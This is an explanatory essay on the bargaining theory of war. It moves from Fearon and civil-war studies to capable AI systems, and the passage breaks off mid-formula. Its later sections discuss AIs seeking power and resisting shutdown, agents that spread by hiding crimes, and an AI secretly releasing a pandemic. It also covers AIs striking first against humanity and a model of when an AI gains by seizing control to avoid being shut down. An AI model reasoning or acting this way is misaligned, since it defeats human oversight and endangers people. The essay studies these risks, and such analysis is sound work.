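Peace between rivals often requires armies, inspections and border defences, but Hanson and Fearon both assume that a peaceful deal costs nothing to keep. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote in a letter quoted by Powell that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

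The officials would face this problem if each had to keep a campaign team ready to deter the other from attacking. Suppose each team costs 12, and one campaign would settle the matter for good and make the teams unnecessary. The officials have only 76 to share if they stay at peace. They still expect 50 and 30 from a fight, a total of 80, so no peaceful split can give each official at least what they expect from fighting.

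*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) argues that several real wars happened because peace would also have been wasteful. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies contained Iraq with sanctions, nearby military bases, no-fly zones and weapons inspections. Coe argues that the United States invaded in 2003 because containment had come to look more expensive than war. He explains the American War of Independence similarly. Colonists had less reason to produce wealth if they expected Britain to take more and more of it, so peace under British rule would have been wasteful too.

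The explanation of the Iraq war depends on what leaders expected, and the war was much longer and more expensive than the Bush administration had forecast. A government that underestimates what a war will cost can easily persuade itself that keeping the peace would cost more.

Fearon's puzzle remains even when peace is expensive, as Coe recognises. If both officials disbanded their teams, they would again have 100 to share, and both could do better than in a fight or an armed peace. They keep the teams because neither can verify that the other's team is gone, or trust the other not to rebuild it. Private information and commitment problems are still the underlying causes, but they can lead to an arms race or sanctions as well as to war. Coe argues that an explanation of a war must therefore also explain why the two sides did not choose one of these other wasteful options.

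Outsiders who prevent a fight can therefore leave the two sides with less in total. Suppose they threaten sanctions that would raise each official's cost of fighting from 10 to 15. A fight would then be worth 45 to one official and 25 to the other, or 70 in total, so they could agree to share the 76 that an armed peace leaves them. Without the sanctions, they expected 80 between them from fighting. Outsiders may still be right to prevent a war, since other people suffer from it, but they would do more good by helping the two sides disarm safely, which would leave 100 to share.

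### What rationality guarantees

If fighting wastes more than keeping the peace, there is always some arrangement, possibly a lottery, that both sides would prefer to a fight. This is true however strongly their desires conflict, and whether or not they are selfish. Rational agents who know each other's strength and what each would lose by fighting, and who can rely on each other's promises, therefore have no good reason to fight over how to divide something. They may still end up with a very unfair division, because which deals both sides would accept depends on who would win a fight.

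Rational parties can still lack the knowledge or trust that a deal requires. In the examples above, one rational official makes an offer that risks a fight, and another starts a fight to avoid relying on a promise. Being rational also doesn't make people dislike fighting. Governments always have secrets and never have a ruler above them, so these conditions alone can't explain why some disputes end in war and most do not. Fearon accepts this objection and answers that the details matter, such as how quickly power is shifting and how much a war would cost.

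Outsiders can also help with the details. An auditor would have prevented the fight over the final offer by revealing what a campaign would cost schools. A treasury would have prevented the fight over the two budgets by setting aside 20 of next year's budget for clinics. Neither remedy requires the officials to care less about their own causes. Researchers later asked whether AI systems could use such remedies more easily than governments do.

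## From 2003: what studies of wars show about selfishness and diversity

If differing desires were enough to cause war, civil wars should be most common in the countries whose people differ most. Researchers can't measure what everybody wants, so they have tested a version of this prediction by comparing countries' ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions. These are a very rough measure of differing desires, since groups that speak different languages may want the same laws, and members of one church may disagree about them.

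In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. They counted 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. Together these wars killed about 16 million people, five times as many as wars between states.

Their best-known measure of diversity is *fractionalisation*, the probability that two people picked at random from a country belong to different groups. If the groups make up shares *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on of the population, fractionalisation is

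*F* = 1 − (*n*₁² + *n*₂² + …).

A country with two equal groups scores 0.5, and a country with ten equal groups scores 0.9.

Ethnically diverse countries had more civil wars, but they were also poorer, and among countries with similar incomes the difference disappeared. A fairly rich and diverse country had about a 5 percent chance of a new civil war over five years, while a fairly poor and homogeneous one had a 15 percent chance. Each $1,000 less in income per person was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a war starting in a given year. The odds were only 18 percent higher with the highest possible level of ethnic diversity than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate runs from odds about 43 percent lower to odds almost two and a half times as high, so the study rules out an enormous effect of diversity but not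 a moderate one.

Fearon and Laitin attribute the pattern to how rebels fight. Between 500 and 2,000 guerrillas can keep a destructive war going for years if they can hide from the government. They hide more easily in mountains, and in poor countries with bad roads and weak police. Grievances and ethnic differences often motivate these rebels. Excluding wars against colonial empires, just over half of the wars were mainly ethnic. But such differences are so common that they can't explain why war breaks out in one country and not in another.

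Fearon and Laitin accept that diversity might also cause war indirectly, by making countries poorer or their governments weaker. If so, comparing countries with the same income would hide part of diversity's effect.

### Two large groups or many small ones

Esteban, Mayoral and Ray argue in *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012) that fractionalisation is the wrong measure for many disputes. They also use *polarisation*, which is high when a country has a few large groups that are far apart. For each ordered pair of groups, they multiply the square of the first group's population share by the second group's share and by the distance between the groups, and add up the results. If every group is at a distance of 1 from every other, a country with two equal groups has a polarisation of 0.25 and a country with ten equal groups has 0.09. Fractionalisation is higher in the country with ten groups.

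The distances come from the family tree of languages. Spanish and Basque belong to unrelated families, so their distance is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven branches out of a possible fifteen, which makes their distance only about 0.04. Language is an imperfect guide to what groups want, but a recent war is much less likely to have changed their languages than their attitudes to each other.

Which measure matters should depend on what the groups are fighting over. Some prizes are public, such as control of the government or the supremacy of one religion. Every member of the winning side enjoys such a prize in full, and losers suffer more the further their own wishes are from the winners'. Polarisation should matter most in these conflicts. Other prizes are private, such as money from oil. The winners have to share it, so members of a small group get more each, and the losers don't care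 who beat them. Here fractionalisation should matter most. In a large population, the value of what people spend on fighting, as a share of what is at stake, is roughly

*α*[*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*F*],

where *P* is polarisation, *F* is fractionalisation and *λ* is the public part of the prize. The number *α* is the weight that people give to the other members of their own group, compared with a weight of 1 for themselves.

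If *α* is 0, the expression is 0. Entirely selfish people leave the fighting to others, so in a large population hardly anybody fights. If *α* is 1 and the prize is entirely public, two equal groups at a distance of 1 spend about a quarter of what is at stake. In this model, concern for one's own group makes a large war possible. However, *α* can also stand for the threats and rewards a group uses to make its members fight, so a high value need not mean that they care about each other.

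Esteban and colleagues tested the theory on 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They counted a country as having a conflict in a five-year period if fighting between the government and rebels killed at least 25 people in any one year. A country more polarised than 80 percent of the others had a 29 percent chance of conflict, compared with 13 percent for a country more polarised than only 20 percent of them. For fractionalisation, the chances were 25 and 12 percent. As the theory predicts, polarisation mattered more where control of the state was worth a lot compared with the country's oil, and fractionalisation mattered more where oil was worth more.

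These results differ from Fearon and Laitin's mainly because Fearon and Laitin tested polarisation only crudely. They checked whether a country had a majority and a sizeable minority, but did not measure the distance between the two groups. The low threshold of 25 deaths does not explain the difference, because polarisation also predicted wars that killed at least 1,000 people in a year, with the probability rising from under 3 percent to almost 10. Esteban and colleagues also included conflicts that were already under way, but this matters little. When they looked only at new conflicts, polarisation still mattered, although the evidence for fractionalisation became weak. The two studies therefore nearly agree about fractionalisation.

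Later studies looked more closely at how groups share power. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, compared groups instead of countries and found that those excluded from government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Bazzi and Gudgeon (2021), in *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions*, studied Indonesia, which split many of its districts into smaller ones. New boundaries that followed group lines could reduce violence, but boundaries that left a district more polarised cancelled that reduction or increased violence, especially around elections in which the winner took control. Moving the boundaries changed whom Indonesians shared a local government with, while the differences between them stayed the same.

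### Greed or grievance

Even if differences between groups predict war poorly, rebels might still fight mainly to enrich themselves. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, Collier and Hoeffler (2000) compared the two motives and argued that the main cause of rebellion was the chance to seize exports such as diamonds. The abstract of a later version, *Greed and grievance in civil wars* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2002), reports that "greed considerably outperforms grievance".

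The published article, *Greed and grievance in civil war* by Collier and Hoeffler (2004), is more careful. It compares opportunities for rebellion with grievances, using 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999, although gaps in the data left only 46 for the main calculation. An average country had an 11.5 percent chance of a new war over five years. The chance was 8.6 percent if the share of boys in secondary school was ten percentage points above average. It was 1 percent with no exports of raw materials and 22 percent with such exports worth a third of national income. Among the measures of grievance, only the dominance of one ethnic group, with between 45 and 90 percent of the population, made a clear difference, while inequality and lack of political rights did not.

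These figures can't show what rebels want. A diamond mine may attract rebels who want to be rich, but its revenue can also buy weapons for rebels who want justice, or corrupt a government until people hate it. Poverty, too, may matter because it makes a rebel's pay attractive or because it makes people angry. Fearon and Laitin prefer a third explanation, that poverty is a sign of weak police. They found no effect of raw material exports. Collier and Hoeffler admit that "we cannot observe motives", and conclude that their evidence fits both rebels who fight for profit and rebels who fight for a cause.

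Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, largely set aside motives and proposed that rebellion will occur wherever it is feasible, whatever its aims. Rebellion is expensive. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, while Britain's main opposition party spent about $50 million. Former French colonies in Africa had a 2.6 percent risk of a new war over five years, compared with the 8.2 percent predicted by their other characteristics. Collier and colleagues attribute the lower risk to France's readiness to send troops, which deterred rebels but also protected some bad governments.

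In 2004 Collier and Hoeffler found that ethnic and religious fractionalisation made war less likely, and that the most fractionalised society would have a quarter of the risk of a homogeneous one. In 2009, using new data, Collier and colleagues found instead that doubling fractionalisation from 18 to 36 percent raised the risk from 4.6 to 6.7 percent. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because much the same team reached opposite results in the two studies.

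Researchers learn more about motives by asking the fighters. *Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2008) surveyed 1,043 former combatants in Sierra Leone and 184 people who had not fought. Poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation made people more likely to join both the rebels and the militias that fought them. Most members of the main rebel group said it had abducted them. Someone who fights to avoid being shot is protecting himself, but his selfishness did not cause the war.

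### Generosity to one's own group

Collier and colleagues doubt that many people rebel for the sake of justice. If a rebellion wins justice for a whole people, those who stayed at home benefit as much as those who fought, so a selfish person would stay at home. But people sometimes risk their lives for their group, and the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tried to explain how such behaviour could have evolved.

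*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) simulates small groups of early humans in which each person inherits two traits. An altruist makes sacrifices to help the rest of the group, and a non-altruist doesn't. A parochial person is hostile to outsiders, and a tolerant one gains by dealing with them peacefully. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are either unwilling to attack outsiders or unwilling to take risks for the group. Parochial altruists sometimes die in battle, but a group with more of them is more likely to win, and the winners' children take over places the losers held.

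For example, suppose 60 of the 100 members of one group are parochial altruists, and 20 of the 100 members of another. Each parochial altruist leaves 0.9 children on average, and everybody else leaves one. Without a war, the share of parochial altruists in the two groups together falls from 40 percent to 37.5 percent. If the first group wins a war and its children take half of the second group's places, the share instead rises to about 47 percent, even though parochial altruists left fewer children than the other members of their own group.

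In the simulations, altruism and parochialism could spread together, but neither could spread alone. Populations spent most of their time in one of two states, either with many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or with mostly tolerant, selfish people and little war.

The model shows only that generosity and hostility could have evolved together. The result depends on how often early humans fought and how many died, which archaeologists dispute. It also doesn't show that generous people today enjoy harming outsiders. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"*, gave members of two groups money to keep or contribute to their own group. They could help their group without affecting the other, or in a way that also took money from the other. Almost everything they gave went to the harmless option. But when they could help their own group only by harming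 the other, many participants still contributed. The two village guardians in the discussion of Hobbes were in that position, since each would attack only to save his own people.

### Money for sacred land

People who fight for a cause may also reject the payments that would settle an ordinary dispute. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza about giving up land, 535 Palestinian refugees about the right to return to their former homes, and 719 Palestinian students about Jerusalem. Participants held the land, the right or Jerusalem sacred if they thought no benefit, however great, could justify giving it up. Among the settlers, 46 percent felt this way about the land.

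The researchers described a possible peace deal that would require the participant's side to give up the sacred thing. Some participants heard only this deal. Others heard that their side would also receive a large amount of money or another material benefit. A third group heard that the enemy would also give up something it held sacred. For example, some settlers heard that the Palestinians would renounce their right of return.

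The offer of money made people who held the disputed thing sacred angrier and more supportive of violence, while the enemy's symbolic sacrifice made them less so. Settlers who did not hold the land sacred did not react to the money this way. *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2010) found a similar reaction among a minority of Iranians for whom nuclear energy had become sacred. Both rewards and punishments made them angrier about giving it up.

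A rational agent can like a deal less when money is added to it. Suppose a settler puts the deal 10 points below the status quo. The money adds 3 points, but appearing to sell the land subtracts 8, so the deal with money is 15 points below. If the Palestinians instead make a sacrifice worth 12 points to the settler, the deal is 2 points above the status quo, and the settler accepts it. This qualifies the argument that two sides can always divide a prize by adding money, because some people care about what they accept as payment. But the experiments measured reactions to imaginary deals, and people who get angry at a deal in a survey may still accept a real one.

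### The American Civil War

Moral commitment, economic interest and fear of losing power all contributed to the American Civil War, which killed roughly 700,000 soldiers between 1861 and 1865. In 1860 slaveholders held almost four million people, whose market price was about three billion dollars. Mississippi's declaration of secession called slavery "the greatest material interest of the world". Many abolitionists had nothing to gain personally from ending slavery, and many of its defenders believed God approved of it.

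The timing of the war had more to do with power. Free and slave states had equal numbers of senators until California joined as a free state in 1850, and by 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. That November Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without an electoral vote from any slave state. He promised to keep slavery out of new territories but leave it alone where it existed, and he was willing to accept a constitutional amendment protecting it there. Seven states left the Union before he took office. South Carolina's declaration predicted that his party would wage war on slavery "until it shall cease throughout the United States". Secessionists faced a commitment problem, because they feared what a growing majority would do later, whatever Lincoln promised now.

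Lincoln feared something similar. He rejected a compromise that would have allowed slavery in the southern territories, and wrote that if his party gave way, the South would soon demand Cuba as a condition of staying in the Union.

A peaceful settlement would have been much cheaper than the war. In March 1862 Lincoln calculated that the government could free every slave in Delaware, at $400 each, for less than half a day's spending on the war. Eighty-seven days' spending would free all the slaves in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the capital. The border states refused the offer. The economist Claudia Goldin later estimated that buying the freedom of every slave in the country would have cost about $2.7 billion at 1860 prices, while she and Frank Lewis put the direct costs of the war at more than $6 billion. Britain had ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying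 slaveholders £20 million, so even a deep moral disagreement about slavery need not end in war, though British slaveholders could not hope to resist Parliament.

The enslaved people had no say in any of these proposals. A deal that kept the peace by preserving slavery might have suited both governments, but it would have left four million people enslaved. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, many of them former slaves who fought for both their own freedom and other people's.

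Soldiers' letters suggest that many other men also fought for more than themselves. In *For Cause and Comrades* (1997), the historian James McPherson drew on the letters and diaries of 1,076 soldiers and found that about two thirds on each side expressed patriotic motives. Only a fifth of the Confederates explicitly defended slavery, although McPherson thinks most took it for granted. Soldiers may have wanted to sound noble to their families, and both armies conscripted some of their men.

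Many white southerners who owned no slaves fought, which economic interest alone does not explain. The war came in 1861, after decades of argument, so moral disagreement alone does not explain its timing. Fear of a shift in power explains the timing better, but slaveholders feared that shift because they wanted to keep slavery.

### Peace between different groups

Most groups that want different things do not fight. Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began over 6,610 country-years, so in an average year about 98 countries out of 100 had no new war. But wars last a long time, and by the 1990s about one country in six had one under way. In an earlier article, *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), they estimated that in Africa only about one in 2,000 potential conflicts between ethnic groups turned violent in any year. Germany, Belgium, Zimbabwe and Algeria all rank near the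 middle for polarisation in Esteban and colleagues' study, but between 1960 and 2008 Germany and Belgium had no years of civil conflict, while Zimbabwe had nine and Algeria twenty-two.

Difference alone is therefore a weak predictor of war, although polarisation seems to raise the risk. The evidence that unselfish motives can contribute to war is stronger, but it comes mostly from experiments, simulations and what fighters say about themselves. Every real war has also involved people who wanted land, money, power or their own survival, so we can't learn from history how often entirely unselfish people would fight.

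## From 2010: whether capable AI systems would avoid conflict

The *paperclip maximiser*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, is an imaginary AI whose only goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. It wants nothing for itself, and would melt itself down if that added one paperclip to the total.

This goal competes with almost everything people want. The AI could use steel, electricity, farmland and the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips. It would also seek power and try to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it make paperclips. These desires are instrumental, like the clinics official's desire for a budget line, so a paperclip maximiser would not come into conflict with an exact copy of itself.

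Kinder goals can have the same effect. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian who cared only about total pleasure would, in theory and with enough power, also want to take people apart, because something else made from the same atoms could probably feel more pleasure.

### Whether competition would make AIs selfish

According to one argument, natural selection will make AIs selfish even if nobody designs them that way. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and copy the ones that succeed.

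Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The agents with the looser rule have more options, so they sometimes do better. If this makes them multiply 10 percent faster in each generation, they will grow from 1 percent of all agents to more than half in 49 generations. Forty-nine human generations would take over a thousand years, but software can go through 49 versions very quickly.

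In this argument, an AI is selfish if its behaviour spreads its own design at the expense of others, regardless of what it wants. A paperclip maximiser would count as selfish if it spread well.

The two arguments are about different dangers. A single paperclip maximiser would be dangerous even without rivals, and its copies would work together. Selection requires many competing AIs, and it could undo the work of careful developers, because less considerate AIs would displace considerate ones. Less competition between companies would weaken this selection but would not change the goal of a paperclip maximiser that already existed.

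Selection favours ruthless AIs only if customers and courts let ruthlessness be profitable. People bred dogs to be tamer than wolves by choosing which animals had young. Similarly, if courts made companies pay heavily for their agents' crimes, law-abiding agents might spread faster. But courts can punish only detected crimes, so the agents that spread might be the ones best at hiding their crimes.

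### How rational AIs could end up fighting

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser dispute 100 tonnes of steel. Fighting would destroy some of it, so both should prefer to share. Clifton asks why highly capable AIs might fight anyway, and builds on Fearon's explanations of war. The AIs may have private information about their strength, or be unable to commit to a deal. They may also fail to coordinate, even if they know each other's strength and always keep their word.

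Suppose each AI must commit to a demand before learning the other's. If the demands total more than 100 tonnes, the AIs fight. If they total less, the AIs split the remainder. The table shows how many tonnes each AI ends up with.

| | Staple AI demands 40 | Staple AI demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI demands 40** | paperclips 50, staples 50 | paperclips 40, staples 60 |
| **Paperclip AI demands 60** | paperclips 60, staples 40 | paperclips 20, staples 20 |

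If the paperclip AI thinks that its rival will demand 60 with probability *q*, it expects 60 − 40*q* from demanding 60 and 50 − 10*q* from demanding 40. Demanding 60 is better if *q* is less than one third. If each AI thinks the probability is one quarter, both demand 60 and end up with 20. Each made the best choice given its beliefs. Being better at keeping commitments would not have helped, because the commitments caused the fight.

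Clifton suggests that AIs could prepare for these clashes with conditional commitments, such as "if our demands conflict, we will try to settle them by another round of bargaining". If that round were sure to end in an even split, both AIs could safely demand 60 at first. But they might make incompatible demands in the second round too, so they would need another fallback.

*Conflict-prone preferences*, such as spite, make all these problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In the earlier dispute over a budget of 100, any split that gave clinics between 50 and 70 was better for both officials than fighting. If AIs replaced the officials, and each disliked its rival getting a unit half as much as it liked getting one itself, the range would shrink to between about 57 and 63. If each disliked its rival's gains as much as it liked its own, only a split of exactly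 60–40 would be as good for both as fighting.

An unforgiving AI would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such AIs with different preferred settlements would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to. A taste for risk can also lead to conflict, and Clifton cites researcher Carl Shulman's 2010 discussion of what this would mean for humans. An AI that needed all 100 tonnes of steel for one huge project, and had no use for less, would prefer a fair chance of winning everything to a guaranteed smaller share. It could draw lots for the steel instead of fighting, but only if it could trust the loser to accept the result.

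AIs could acquire such preferences in training. Suppose developers make two AIs compete and keep whichever scores higher. They would keep an AI that earns 8 points and holds its rival to 3, but not one that earns 10 and lets its rival earn 11. This rewards spite, much as the simulated wars of Choi and Bowles rewarded hostility to outsiders. An AI that learns its preferences from people may also copy vengefulness that those people would reject on reflection.

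Clifton argues informally that this list of causes is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. When agents have no secrets, can commit to cooperating if the others do, and can draw lots together, they have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must lack information, a way to commit or a way to draw lots. When a better equilibrium exists, they can still get stuck in a worse one, like the altruistic drivers on their detours, or misjudge each other's choices, like the AIs that both demanded 60. An agent might also refuse to cooperate because it expects its rival to punish cooperation, but Clifton considers this unlikely. The argument doesn't cover AIs that make ordinary mistakes, which might fight for many other reasons.

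### Proofs and promises between AIs

AIs may be much better than governments at proving how willing they are to fight, because they might be able to let others examine their programs.

Suppose an AI negotiates for schools against a rival over a budget of 100. If they fight, it has a 0.4 chance of winning the budget. Fighting would cost it 5, 15 or 30, and the rival doesn't know which, so it will accept as little as 35, 25 or 10 respectively. An AI with a cost of 5 will prove this to get a better offer. If an AI stays silent, its rival can therefore conclude that its cost is at least 15. An AI with a cost of 15 will then offer proof too, so that its rival doesn't mistake it for one with a cost of 30. Only an AI with a cost of 30 has no reason to offer proof, so the rival can infer its cost from its silence. The rival learns the cost in every case and can make an offer that avoids a fight.

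Economists call this process unravelling. It can fail if the proof would also expose a weakness, as Japan would have exposed its plan of attack by proving its strength to Russia in 1904. Clifton suggests that AIs could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that would inspect each other and report only what the AIs needed to know to reach a deal.

AIs might also be better at keeping promises. Two AIs could agree on a treaty, jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry it out, and hand control to that successor. In the dispute over two years' budgets, a successor built to give clinics 20 of the second budget would have prevented the fight.

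Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight despite these advantages. First, making themselves easier to inspect could take time and resources, and an AI that stopped to do so might fall behind its rivals. Second, AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or understand each other's programs. Third, some facts may always be too complicated to prove. For example, if rivals could learn how hard a vast AI civilisation would fight only by simulating it in thousands of wars, they might never find out. The first two problems could pass as AIs improved, but a war in the meantime might do permanent damage.

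A better ability to commit can also make threats more dangerous. Suppose one AI threatens to destroy 40 units of another's resources unless it receives 20, and carrying out the threat would use up 5 of its own. If it can't commit to carrying out the threat, its victim can safely refuse, and nothing is lost. Now suppose it can commit, but 30 percent of victims still refuse, perhaps because they have committed themselves never to give in. The AI gains 20 from each victim who gives in and loses 5 on each who refuses. It gains 12.5 on average, so it makes the threat. Each refusal destroys 45 units in total, which averages 13.5 per threat. Clifton concludes that improving commitment a little could increase the total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent fights caused by broken promises and secrets.

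### Clever decisions and generosity

Some theorists of rational choice argue that an agent should consider that other agents who reason as it does will make the same choice. AIs that followed this advice could escape some Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the lobbying example, each cause got 50 if neither official lobbied and 40 if both did. Two AIs with the same program, one acting for each cause, could conclude that either both or neither would lobby, and therefore choose not to.

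Each of these AIs holds back to get more for its own cause, not out of generosity. If one learned that its rival would hold back no matter what, it would lobby and take 70.

A paperclip maximiser would reason the same way about humans. If people had created it by accident, sparing them would not produce any more paperclips. It would have a reason to repay them only if it expected this to produce more paperclips, for example because they had built it only after predicting that it would repay them. An AI that cared slightly about people might still spare them, since keeping everyone alive would take a small share of its resources. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but it depends on what the AI wants, and a better theory of choice would not make an indifferent AI care about people.

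### The argument over property rights for AIs

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights to keep the peace between humans and AIs with other goals. Barnett expects such AIs to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. If people could modify these AIs or shut them down at any time, the AIs would have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape. If the AIs could own property, make contracts and bring legal claims, they could pursue their goals openly. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs. People would also lose little by granting these rights if AIs turned out to share human goals, since the AIs could give their earnings away.

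For example, suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of seizing resources worth 100 and gets nothing if it fails, so rebelling has an expected value of 30. It will rebel if obeying the law gets it only 10, but it will obey if property rights let it earn 40 by trading. If its chance of success rises above 40 percent, it will rebel even with those rights.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that this was like ending burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law allows, some AI will want something it forbids. An AI that is allowed to own property but not to evade taxes or stockpile weapons will look for ways to do what is forbidden in secret. Byrnes originally wrote that a competent AI would act deceptively whenever it wanted something that others didn't want it to have, and that this was inevitable among agents with "non-identical preferences".

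Barnett answered that people also have different preferences, yet mostly live in peace. Citing Fearon, Barnett argued that rational agents fight because bargaining breaks down, not only because their values differ. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability, for example, would do better to buy steel than to risk prison or deactivation by stealing it. Barnett made an exception for AIs that wanted to steal or destroy for its own sake, but thought they would be a small minority.

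Barnett was right about the original claim, and Byrnes changed it to say that a competent AI will "brainstorm" deceptive strategies. The new version is much easier to defend. An agent looking for the best way to get what it wants has no reason to ignore dishonest ways unless it cares about honesty, though it may find that none of them is worth using.

Byrnes then gave an example in which an AI does gain from dishonesty. It could profit by secretly releasing a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. Suppose it owns 100, would own 200 if it got away with this, and would lose everything if caught. With a 40 percent chance of being caught, it would own 120 on average, which is more than it has now, so it goes ahead. Fearon's argument implies that both sides would prefer a deal in which people paid the AI to leave them alone. Byrnes replied that this deal is extortion. The AI might be able to release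 a pandemic in secret but unable to threaten one openly, and if people did pay, the same AI or another could return five minutes later and ask for far more.

The example fits Fearon's explanation of why deals fail, although Byrnes concluded that Fearon's argument doesn't apply. People don't know which AI is planning an attack, and the AI can't guarantee that it won't threaten them again. Property rights address neither problem. Better detection would help, since the attack in this example stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds one half. Barnett also argued that a pandemic would be a bad plan in the near future, because it would disrupt the economy that AIs depend on and the survivors would retaliate.

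Byrnes argued that if AIs became far stronger than people, they could agree among themselves to take everything people own. People could offer them a deal to avoid a war, but the terms would get worse for people as fighting took fewer resources and carried less risk for the AIs. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist, and even that would be better for both sides than a war.

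This follows from the bargaining range. If AIs would win a war over something worth 100 with probability *p*, and would lose *c* by fighting whether or not they won, they will reject any deal that leaves people more than 100(1 − *p*) + *c*. With even odds and a loss of 20, people could keep up to 70. If the AIs were 95 percent sure of winning and would lose 5 by fighting, people could keep at most 10. As *p* approaches 1 and *c* approaches 0, the most people could keep approaches zero. Fearon's argument shows that both sides would prefer some deal to war, but the weaker side could still fare very badly under it.

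Barnett replied that AIs would create so much wealth that people could still retire comfortably, but acknowledged not having fully defended this view. The reply is stronger than it may seem, because if the economy grew a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would be ten times the size of today's entire economy. But people would need some way to keep that 1 percent.

Barnett also argued that AIs would have less reason to harm people as people lost influence, just as modern states have little reason to fear hunter-gatherers. But settlers who did not fear hunter-gatherers often drove them out anyway because they wanted their land. Barnett recognised a similar problem with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests. Unlike animals, people can negotiate, and they might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. Barnett added that AIs might adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents,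 since each could one day be weaker than newer AIs. That would give AIs a reason to protect one another, but the norm could leave people out.

The two also disagreed about why people obey norms. Barnett thought that people learn to cooperate because cheating usually fails. Byrnes thought that most people care deeply about acting in ways that people they respect would approve of, so honest police and judges can control the few who don't. If nearly all AIs lacked this motive, the enforcers would also cheat whenever they would benefit. Another commenter, aogara, replied that religious toleration, democracy and property law had let people with very different values live together. That is good evidence that institutions matter. But the Huguenots lost their rights once they could no longer defend them, and people might be in a similar position if AIs ran the institutions.

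### Goldstein on war between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. AIs with power comparable to humanity's could act together without a state, for example through strikes, large companies or guerrilla war.

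Goldstein thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Measures of AI ability, such as the share of exam questions a system gets right, don't translate into odds of victory. There have been no wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and people don't understand well how AI systems reach their decisions. If both sides were too confident of winning, there might be no deal that both preferred to war. Some people might not consider a deal at all, because they believe an AI can only ever be a tool.

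Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently and may bluff. Bluffing fits Fearon's account of how rational sides come to fight, but if the sides reach different conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them is probably reasoning badly.

Shifts in power are a bigger worry. AIs become more capable as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve one another. People would be in the same position as the clinics official, who fought because next year's odds would be worse. AIs that expected an attack might strike first. It would also be hard to compromise over what each side most wanted, because the concessions would themselves shift power. AIs would be stronger in the next round of bargaining if people let them improve themselves a little, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch.

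The two sides might find it hard to limit a war once it had started. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or refrained from using gas because each could expect the same in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. AIs might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in exchange, and their data centres might stand inside human cities.

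Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. People could also publish a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers they would destroy if AIs attacked that city. Like Barnett, Goldstein suggests property and contract rights, because trade would give both sides more to lose from a war. Peter Salib and Goldstein argue for such rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

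Some of these remedies work against each other. In the earlier example, an AI that earned 40 by trading obeyed the law because rebelling was worth only 30. If it spent its earnings on computers that raised its chance of winning to 50 percent, it would rebel. Giving AIs rights therefore seems safest when combined with limits on how fast they gain power, though AIs would have a reason to resist those limits. AIs would also have to trust people not to confiscate their property later, which would require courts that could rule against people.

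### When an AI gains by seizing control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would do better by taking control from people than by cooperating. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* in each period, after which it earns nothing. It values a reward in the next period at *γ* times the same reward now, where *γ* is less than 1. Cooperating is then worth

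1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If the AI seizes control, it pays a cost *C* and misses the current period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. This is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. The AI gains by seizing control if

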